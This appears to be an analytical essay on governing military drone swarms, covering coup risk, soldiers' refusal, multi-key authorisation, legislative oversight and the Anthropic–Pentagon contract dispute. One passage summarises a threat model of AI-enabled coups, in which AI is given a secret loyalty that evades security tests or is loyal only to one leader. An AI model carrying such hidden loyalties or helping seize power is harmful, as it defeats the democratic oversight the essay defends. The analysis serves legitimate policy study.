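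With soldiers, decentralising control does affect who holds political power, because an officer who is free to move troops can use them in a coup. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), describes how rulers who fear coups centralise command and restrict training, even when this makes them lose battles. Saddam Hussein controlled his generals tightly early in the Iran–Iraq War and gave them more freedom only after the defeats of 1986. A swarm eases this dilemma because a ruler can leave details such as routes to the drones without having to trust an officer who might plot a coup.

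### Machines that vote

*The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) reports that when the Pentagon tested its Perdix drones in 2016, it announced that they "collectively decide that a mission has been accomplished" and then fly on to the next one. The drones determined whether they had finished missions that people had set for them.

A citizen's vote counts because the citizen has interests and has to live with the result, whereas a drone's vote is the output of a sensor and a formula and represents nobody. Suppose an army contributes 60 drones to a swarm and an interior ministry contributes 40, and each drone scores targets by its owner's formula. If the two formulas produce different results, the army wins every majority vote. Without persuading anyone, the ministry could reverse this by buying 21 more drones, which would give it 61 votes to the army's 60.

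Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence either. In the line of three averaging drones, the two followers gave every heading they observed the same weight, yet both converged on the heading an operator had fixed for the third.

The members of a swarm also cannot change the objective they were given. A swarm may vote on which of three bridges to guard, but it can choose to guard a hospital or return to base only if somebody programmed those options. Software that learns during a mission might drift towards an aim nobody intended, but that would be a loss of control and would not give the public more say.

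Democracies do sometimes ask people to vote within limits they cannot change. A jury, for example, has to apply the law as it stands. But jurors are citizens, and the public can elect a legislature that changes the law.

Drones could represent people if, for example, each of 50 districts wrote the rules for one drone, could see how it voted and could rewrite its rules afterwards. The swarm's choices would then reflect what the districts wanted. A central computer that added up the districts' instructions would reflect their wishes equally well. The arrangement is therefore democratic because the districts can inspect and rewrite the rules, whether or not the drones vote.

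### Control through shared rules

Galloway (2004), a media theorist, explains in *Protocol* how a network without a centre can still be under control. Galloway argues that control of the internet had moved into the technical rules, or protocols, that every computer must follow to take part. Critics often overlooked this and described the internet as ungoverned because it had no central command. Drivers can choose among many roads but have to stop at the red lights on all of them. In the same way, any two computers can exchange data without going through a hub, provided that both follow the same protocol.

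The internet also has a hierarchy. The rules for moving data treat all machines as equals, but the Domain Name System, which turns names into numerical addresses, is built like a tree. A computer looking up www.rhizome.org first asks a root server. The root server directs it to the machine in charge of "org", which directs it to the one in charge of "rhizome", which supplies the address. Each branch has power over everything below it. Removing China from the root would cause great disruption, and nobody would have to touch a computer in China to do it. Galloway claims that such an edit could make China vanish from the internet within 24 hours, but that goes too far, because computers can still connect by numerical address and Chinese operators could run their own copy of the root.

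Drones that share out tasks as equals still need a common message format and credentials from a higher authority, so a swarm with no leader in flight can be under a strict hierarchy on the ground. Withdrawing credentials has the same weakness as deleting a name, because the withdrawal will not reach a drone that is out of contact. An expiry time reduces this problem: if credentials lapse after six hours, mutineers who seize 200 drones can use them for at most six hours after the ministry stops renewing the credentials.

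In other respects the internet differs from a swarm. Its protocols mostly handle messages without regard to their content, while a swarm's rules specify what counts as a target. One thesis reproduced in *Galloway on Protocol* is that a protocol must accept everything, whoever sent it, but an armed drone has to reject any command it cannot authenticate. Galloway can describe protocol as a technique of "voluntary regulation" because internet users, unlike drones, have purposes of their own, which they pursue by following the rules.

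The internet and military swarms also differ in who writes their rules. Galloway describes the internet's standards makers as a "self-selected oligarchy" of engineers. Anyone with something to contribute could join, though three of the 25 or so pioneers came from the same high school in Los Angeles. The engineers published their work for anyone to use. A military swarm's rules come from a ministry and its contractors, who keep most of them secret. Galloway regards secret, proprietary control as opposed to protocol, so a swarm that belongs to one army is close to the opposite of the networks the book describes.

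Suppose three allied countries agree on a message format so that their drones can operate as one swarm, and the format includes a message for approving a target but none for withdrawing the approval. All three governments may have promised their voters that an officer can call off an attack, but no officer could do so across the shared swarm. The engineers who wrote the format would have made a political decision by leaving out that message, perhaps without noticing.

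### Governing a swarm without steering it

Hälterlein examines why armed forces came to want machines that nobody steers, drawing on American strategy papers, doctrine, company statements and robotics research. From the early 1980s, complexity scientists studied ant colonies, markets and societies as systems whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from their parts. Military thinkers applied the idea to soldiers and later to robots because they wanted the adaptability of natural swarms. According to Hälterlein, this also made the swarms unpredictable, because adaptability and unpredictability come from the same interactions.

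People control such a swarm indirectly, through its members' rules and the commander's intent. Intervening too little may leave dangerous group behaviour unchecked, but intervening too much may destroy the swarm's adaptability or cause the behaviour people wanted to prevent. Hälterlein compares this balancing to the way liberal governments manage a population, by working through people's own habits instead of commanding each person. In the military's vision of "human–swarm teaming", the commander becomes one node in a network and exchanges information with the machines.

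This is a sound account of the engineering, since repeated orders can scatter a swarm. The comparison with a population is weaker, because people have rights against a liberal government and can vote it out. "Node" is also a poor word for a commander's authority, because the commander is the only node that a court can try or a minister can dismiss.

Hälterlein wants to keep legal limits on swarms, but argues that the law should examine people and machines together, not separately. This helps investigators, who need to know how each affected the other. It helps voters less, because they can't remove a combination of people and machines from office as they can a minister.

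Even early advocates of military swarming wanted some central direction. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose 2000 RAND study did much to popularise the idea, insisted that somebody must retain "topsight", an overall view of the operation. Somebody also has to decide how much unplanned behaviour is acceptable. For example, whether drones may spread half a kilometre beyond their assigned street depends on who lives there. If a named official makes that decision, they can be required to defend it.

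### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have usually needed many people to fight for them. Cheap muskets and mass conscription increased that need in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. Rulers do not have to give machines a reason to fight, and machines do not desert when a war is unjust.

A coup can succeed or fail depending on whether soldiers will follow its leaders. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers because President de Gaulle was moving towards independence for Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast, which conscripts heard on transistor radios. Many refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, argues that officers generally want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries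 to guess what the others will do. This helps explain why a broadcast can matter so much. A swarm follows whoever holds valid credentials, so a broadcast could not change what it does.

The law supports soldiers who refuse orders, within limits. Under customary humanitarian law, soldiers who obey an unlawful order are criminally responsible if they knew it was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. British, Indian, South African and Belgian military manuals include a duty to disobey unlawful orders. The French and Cameroonian manuals more cautiously require soldiers to state their objections.

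A swarm reduces the number of people who can refuse a ruler's orders. The OFFSET exercise achieved roughly one supervisor per 100 machines with expert operators. At that ratio, 10,000 machines need 100 supervisors. Suppose each person whom the ruler approaches has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does so is about 37% for 100 supervisors (0.99¹⁰⁰) and practically zero for 10,000 soldiers.

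The ruler can also choose whom to approach. If only 5% of a force of 10,000 would fire on a peaceful crowd, the ruler still has 500 willing people. They would struggle to hold a capital on foot, but the swarm needs only 100.

Refusal during the operation may also achieve less. If ten of the 100 supervisors walk out, the other 90 can take over their machines by supervising about 111 each. A refusal grounds the machines only if the supervisor who refuses can lock them.

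These figures hold only if people decide independently. In practice they watch each other, as the troops in Algiers did, so mass refusal and mass obedience are both more likely than the formula implies.

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers from AI that is more capable than people. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people who build military AI could give it a secret loyalty that security tests miss. A few officials could gain sole access to powerful AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Davidson discusses the paper in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

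The paper describes a future risk, and a swarm with 100 supervisors still depends on people. But the first two dangers can arise earlier. A swarm that accepts one person's credentials is already loyal to that person in the relevant sense, and a hidden maintenance account would give a manufacturer secret power over a swarm.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines also loses the people who might have stopped those machines from turning against the ruler.

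### How well the argument stands up

One reply is that the machines need mechanics as well as the 100 supervisors. Suppose each machine needs one hour of maintenance for every ten hours of use, and all 10,000 operate for 12 hours a day. Each then runs for 84 hours a week and needs 8.4 hours of maintenance, for a total of 84,000 hours. At 60 hours a week per person, that takes 1,400 people, any of whom could stop work. This is a real check on a long occupation. It is a weak check on a coup, which may last only one night, because that night's maintenance can wait.

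Software firms and other suppliers can refuse too. In April 2018 more than 3,100 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June Google announced that it would let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. A supplier's refusal has most effect when no other company will take the work, and it comes too late once the military has the drones. A company that could switch them off remotely would have more power to stop a coup, but it could also disarm an elected government during a war.

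A stronger objection is that soldiers often obey. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. The authorities imprisoned Xu, and the army went in under other officers and killed civilians in June. One refusal achieves little unless others join it, and the punishment for refusing is harshest under the governments where refusal is most needed.

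Soldiers also stage coups. A government that replaces most of its army with machines has less reason to fear a mutiny, but more reason to fear whoever can command the machines.

The legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard have proposed that military AI should warn its users when an order appears to be unlawful, or even block it. This could help a conscientious officer who is tired or under pressure from colleagues. It does much less against a ruler who controls the software, because the ruler can remove the block, unlike a soldier's conscience, with an update.

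The argument from refusal is therefore strongest for short operations against a government's own people. It is weaker for a long war, because the swarm's owners need mechanics, factories and new software every week. In either case, a country that wants to keep the check has to build it into the swarm's command system, because it can no longer rely on the number of people involved to provide it.

### Splitting authority over a swarm

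The obvious way to do this is to require more than one person's approval. Suppose there are three keyholders. Each has a 10% chance of going along with an unlawful order and, separately, a 10% chance of being out of reach when a lawful order is urgent. If they behave independently, the rules compare as follows:

| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that a lawful order fails |
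|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A single keyholder would have a 10% chance of failing in each way, so the two-of-three rule makes both failures less likely. But if the same ruler appointed all three keyholders and they always do as the ruler wishes, they act as one person and the first column no longer applies.

Giving two people keys does not always mean that both judge the order. American missile crews need two officers to launch, but those officers confirm that the order is genuine and do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for that job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. In a swarm, a second keyholder who checks only a digital signature would protect against a forged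 order but not against a bad one. Longo warns that logs, reviews and formal authorisations can demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement. To guard against bad orders, the second keyholder must see the area, the target types and the reason for the order, and be able to refuse it without losing their job.

Requiring three people to approve every shot would make a swarm useless against incoming missiles. It makes more sense to require several people's approval for slower decisions, such as launching armed drones inside the country, adding new types of target, issuing new credentials and installing software. Software matters most, because anyone who can update the swarm alone can delete the rule that requires a second person's approval.

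A government can also divide the machines between commands. If two commands each hold 5,000 drones with separate credentials, someone who captures one command controls at most half the drones, but the two fleets cannot easily cover for each other in a war. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which guards against a secret loyalty in one company's AI. Using several providers would not help if they all used the same software component and that component contained the flaw.

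Decentralised control is not democratic by itself. Three generals who have overthrown a government could use a two-of-three rule. Even in a democracy, a president who appoints two of the three keyholders can do without the third, so the rule has to require approval from someone the president cannot dismiss. That person also needs a deputy with the same protection. Otherwise, a president who wants to act alone can wait until the keyholder is out of reach and declare an emergency.

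## Making the use of swarms answerable to legislatures and the public

Protecting a keyholder from dismissal by the president requires a law, and the legislatures that would have to pass it already struggle to control how governments use force. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Deeks (2020) argues that autonomy will weaken their control further. Deeks was writing about cyber operations in which software attacks other software without waiting for a person, so only part of the argument applies to swarms.

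### What swarms share with cyber operations

Legislatures were losing influence over the use of force before militaries had autonomous weapons. Many constitutions let the executive respond to a sudden attack without parliament's approval, and the executive holds most of the secret information. Governments have also moved from large wars to small operations that need little public support. According to Deeks, legislators can check the executive only if they receive reliable information, understand the weapons and have time to decide.

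Autonomous cyber tools are even harder for legislatures and the public to oversee. Budgets may not describe a tool in enough detail for legislators to learn that it exists. Members of Congress spent months trying to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations. Legislators who obtain such documents may still not understand the technology, and officials can also misunderstand it. In 2013 the US government admitted that the National Security Agency had misdescribed a phone-records programme to a court, partly because its own departments had no shared understanding of how the system worked. A tool that responds at machine speed also leaves no time for consultation, and journalists cannot find out what happened in a cyber war by visiting the scene.

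Swarms are much easier to see, because factories build them, crews transport them, and people on the ground film them. But footage of the V2U attack in May 2025 didn't show whether an operator had a link to the drones. A parliament might likewise learn of an attack within the hour and still not know which mode the swarm was in or whether anyone had approved the target.

Speed is a good reason for not consulting parliament when drones are defending a ship, which most constitutions leave to the executive anyway, but not when an attack has taken months to plan. Ukraine prepared Operation Spider's Web for eighteen months, which left time to brief a small committee, although secrecy might have been a reason not to. The fighting after launch does move too fast for legislators. Deeks cites a UN study that compares clashes between autonomous systems to stock market "flash crashes", in which algorithms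 react to each other before anyone can intervene. Two swarms patrolling a border could escalate in this way if each treated the other's evasive manoeuvres as an attack. Legislators can't vote during such an exchange, but they can require limits on escalation beforehand.

Of the argument's points, the low risk to soldiers fits swarms best. Fewer voters will question a war in which their country loses only machines than one that may kill their children. US governments have claimed that the president needs prior approval only for "war in a constitutional sense", which depends partly on how many troops are sent and what dangers they face. By that standard, a president would rarely need approval to use a swarm whose operators are far from the fighting.

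Legislators find it hard to end a war once troops are in danger, because cutting off funding looks like abandoning the troops. Deeks notes that legislators have more room to condemn an operation that ends quickly or puts few troops on the ground. Stopping a swarm campaign should therefore be politically easier than withdrawing support from a garrison, although a vote held after an attack that lasted one evening can only prevent further attacks.

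Deeks extended the argument in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. In a podcast about the book, also called *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe the outer box as the secrecy around national security and the inner one as AI whose workings people cannot easily explain. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, summarises the effect on Congress. Legislators may not know how autonomous a weapon is, why it failed or whether its autonomy contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not want to know, because both American parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

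The book proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security, require reports and notifications, and create a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel objects that notification works best for separate events, such as a covert operation, whereas some military AI runs all day in the background. This is less of a problem for a swarm, because somebody has to launch it. Congress would still have to decide which events require notice. Notice of every engagement would produce more reports than the committee could review, while notice of every launch might not reveal that operators had turned off human approval partway through. It would be more useful to require notice the first time each operating mode is used in combat.

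### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It established the "appropriate levels of human judgment" test that the United States has defended in Geneva. Patel points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate," name anyone to define it, or specify who would be accountable if a weapon broke the law of war.

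The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including some supervised defences for bases and ships. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt if they have no autonomous mode. A swarm is therefore exempt if its software always requires operators to approve every target, but not if somebody can switch that requirement off. A changed version of an approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ enough from the original.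 Weekly software updates could go without a new review if officials compare each version only with the one before it, so they should compare it with the version that passed review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review for an urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. Such waivers are reasonable in a war, but they should expire. Otherwise, a waiver granted in an emergency could let a swarm stay in service for years without senior review.

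A larger weakness of these rules is that the department wrote them and can rewrite them without a vote. Deeks observes in the book that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own use of AI in national security.

### What Congress has to be told

Congress has mostly asked for information instead of setting limits. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

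The notices let a committee ask why the department loosened a rule, but they arrive after the decision and give Congress no power to block it. The reports could also omit weapons that can easily be made autonomous. Suppose the Army buys 5,000 drones that divide targets among themselves but need an operator's approval to attack. These drones are exempt from senior review, so a report based on the approvals from that review might not mention them. If a software update later lets them attack without human approval, the committee would first learn of the swarm after troops already had the drones. The reports should therefore cover any weapon that needs only a software change to become autonomous.

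Cyber operations offer a model for faster notice. The US military must tell the congressional defence committees within 48 hours about certain sensitive cyber operations outside areas where it is already fighting. Deeks wants more committees to receive these reports, because the consequences also concern diplomats and intelligence overseers. A similar law could require notice within 48 hours when a swarm first attacks in a new country, including whether people approved the targets. Limits set in advance would still be necessary, because two countries can come close to war within 48 hours.

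### War powers

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or at most 90, unless Congress approves. The resolution doesn't define "hostilities". In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because they exposed few Americans to danger.

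The Trump administration took the same position in 2025 about its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. As the 60-day limit approached, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, partly because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans.

If that reading is right, the law's time limit may never apply to a swarm whose operators the enemy cannot reach. The text gives the reading some support, since it refers to introducing US armed forces into hostilities and dates from the end of the Vietnam War, when Congress was worried about troops. But the swarm is still attacking people, and their government may retaliate against Americans elsewhere. A swarm campaign could therefore start a larger war that Congress never had a chance to debate.

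Eric Jensen, a scholar whom Deeks cites, would extend the duty to notify Congress to military capabilities used in violation of another state's sovereignty. Deeks thinks this might cover too many operations and expects a president would veto it, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress can also set conditions before a crisis. In 2018 it authorised cyber responses to sustained campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. For swarms, an authorisation could name the enemy, the region and the types of target, and expire after a year. The law needs to specify the types of target as well as the enemy because naming the enemy is a weak limit if the software can't tell whose vehicle it is attacking.

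### Germany's vote before deployment

Germany's Constitutional Court has held that the armed forces need the Bundestag's approval before any armed deployment abroad that is not defensive. The government's request must set out the mission, area, legal basis, capabilities of the force, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later.

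In cases of imminent danger, the government can act first but must promptly ask the Bundestag for approval afterwards. If the Bundestag refuses, the deployment must end. This exception works less well for swarms, because an attack may be over before parliament meets, and the vote would then come too late to stop it.

The cap on soldiers is a poor way to limit a force of machines. If each soldier flies one drone, a mandate for 100 soldiers allows 100 drones in the air at once. If each soldier supervised 100 machines, as the OFFSET experts did, the same mandate would allow 10,000. The statute also defines a deployment as one in which soldiers are involved in armed action, or likely to be. If soldiers supervised a swarm abroad from a base in Germany, lawyers could argue about whether parliament had to vote. The Bundestag could settle both points by insisting that each mandate limit the number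 of machines, name the permitted modes and cover operators at home.

Prior approval is also limited because the governing parties usually hold a majority and rarely vote against their own ministers. Even so, it makes the government give its reasons in public before the drones leave. The British government has accepted since 2011 that the House of Commons should normally debate a deployment first. The Commons voted down military action in Syria in 2013, but in 2018 the government carried out limited airstrikes there without consulting it. The French government must notify parliament within three days of intervening but needs a vote only after four months, when many swarm operations would already be over.

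### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other robots. It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such powers, which include buying equipment and shaping careers, normally belong to services like the Army and Navy. A team called Project Agincourt, which answers directly to Hegseth, is preparing the command. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

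The Pentagon's main reason is speed of adaptation. American drone programmes are scattered, and the military has had trouble buying cheap drones in large numbers. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Frontline units would get more say over money and work directly with their suppliers. The argument is serious, because a drone that takes years to buy may be useless against current jamming. A single headquarters could also help Congress, which would have one commander to question instead of a dozen programme offices.

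The objection to combining these roles is that if one organisation buys a swarm, changes its software and sends it into combat, there may be nobody outside it who can reject a dangerous update. A unit under pressure would welcome a change like the lowered threshold in the convoy case. Deeks also expects autonomy to shift influence from lawyers and diplomats towards the people who build and operate the tools, although writing the rules in advance could give other departments a say. Congress could require outside involvement by law, for example by having an office outside the command approve any update that changes what a swarm may attack.

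Congress is open to the idea. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a robot-warfare command under a four-star general in its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt, although the Senate can pass this type of budget measure by simple majority.

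*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable for the command. The Pentagon plans to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by 31 December and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation by statute, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

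Delegation is an ordinary practice, but the secretary can delegate only powers that the secretary already has, so a command created that way would be weaker than the one Hegseth announced. It would still have a staff, a budget request and perhaps a fleet. Legislators would find it harder to impose conditions on a working headquarters than on a plan, so their best opportunities come early. The Senate has to confirm a four-star commander, and senators could ask the nominee to commit to reporting every mode in which the command's swarms attack without human approval.

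### Anthropic's contract limits

Congress left the limits on autonomous weapons largely to the Pentagon, but one supplier, Anthropic, wrote its own into a contract, barring the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits led to a dispute.

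The limits were already in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

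The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to treat the company as a risk after its refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

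Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The first designation is no longer in effect, but the second stands unless the court reverses the ruling.

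The best argument for letting suppliers set such limits is that they know where their products fail. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A manufacturer that believed this and sold the model for that purpose anyway would share the blame for the result. "Lawful" is also a loose standard. Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy, so a use it forbids may still be lawful, and the department can relax it without Congress.

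The best argument against letting companies set limits on military use is democratic, since voters can't remove a company's directors and a company can drop its limits for a better contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. An elected government needs to be able to decide how its forces fight. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors, but objected to punishing one for its views.

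The appeals court was also worried about safety in combat. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An unexpected refusal could certainly get people killed, but the contract clause could not have caused one. In the San Francisco case, it was undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model, could not enforce its limits technically and could not see directly how the military used Claude. The government also conceded there that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

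Those facts also show how weak the contract limit was, because a company that can't see a violation has to rely on the customer to report it. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, as it did when Google left Project Maven. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain national security agencies at all, because the companies have pressed for military adoption and warned against regulation.

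The severity of the government's response may do more lasting harm to oversight than the loss of the clause. Legislators depend on suppliers to admit what their products can't do, and a supplier that has seen a competitor lose its government business may keep quiet about a fault. Congress could protect suppliers that report technical limits to a committee while leaving the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. If legislators agree with a company's restriction on use, they should put it into law, where it would bind every supplier and the public could see who voted for it.

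### What an overseer should ask

The three tables below separate what a government can publish from what it should give only to a committee whose members and staff have security clearance. The test is whether publication would help an enemy defeat the swarm. A government can usually publish whether a person approves each target, but it may need to give the exact score at which the software attacks only to the committee, because an enemy could disguise its vehicles to stay below that score.

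Before funding a swarm, legislators need to know what it could become as well as what it does now:

| Question | What to publish | What the committee should see |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions can the swarm take without a person, including in modes that are switched off? | The list of actions and the office that can enable each mode | The technical conditions for each mode |
| Did it pass senior review, or did it receive an exemption or a waiver? | The outcome, the date and any expiry | The full review and legal advice |
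| Which software changes require a new review? | The rule and the office that applies it | Past changes and any access the supplier keeps |
| What has the supplier warned against? | The subject of each contractual limit | The contract and known failures |

A minister who says only that "a human is always in control" has not answered the first question. The committee should ask to attend a trial, as Deeks also recommends, and see how many planted errors the operators catch. It needs staff who can understand the trial. In 2004 the Hungarian parliament's defence committee had a budget of €4,000, which would not pay for much expert advice. A parliament with so little money could set up an independent commission of experts with security clearance. Deeks suggests that such a body report to the legislature and publish an unclassified version of its report.

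Before deployment, the questions turn to the particular operation:

| Question | What to publish | What the committee should see |
|---|---|---|
| What is the legal authority, and when does it end? | The legal basis, the country and the end date | The exact area and the plan |
| How many machines may operate at once, and how many people will supervise them? | The maximum number of machines and the minimum number of supervisors | Trial results at the busiest expected rate |
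| What will the machines do if they lose contact? | Confirmation that testers have checked this | The programmed response, which an enemy could trigger by jamming |

Some operations depend on surprise, and even the country where the swarm will be used may have to stay secret until the attack begins. The committee can receive the answers first, and the public can receive its version later, by a deadline fixed in advance. Without that deadline, the government may keep postponing publication.

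After an incident, the committee needs evidence that the government hasn't selected:

| Question | What to publish | What the committee should see |
|---|---|---|
| Who was killed or injured, and where? | The number, the place and how families can claim compensation | Names that would put survivors in danger |
| Did a person approve the target? | Yes or no, and the office responsible for the mode | The order and the approval record |
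| Are other swarms using the same software? | Whether the military has grounded them | The fault and every affected version |
| Who is investigating? | The investigator, the deadline and the findings | The complete logs, including readings that disagreed |

Officials will be tempted to classify all of this. Patel describes a useful precedent from surveillance law, in which Congress required the government to review important secret court opinions for release. The published opinions are often redacted, but the public has learned from them how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. A swarm report could follow the same procedure, with a reason for each deletion and a date for reconsidering it.

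Legislators also need to be able to act when a government's answer is unsatisfactory. They could release the money for each autonomous mode every six months, and only after the committee has received the reports due. If a government refused to tell the committee whether a person had approved the target in a fatal attack, funding for the mode used in that attack would lapse, but the swarm could keep operating in its other modes.
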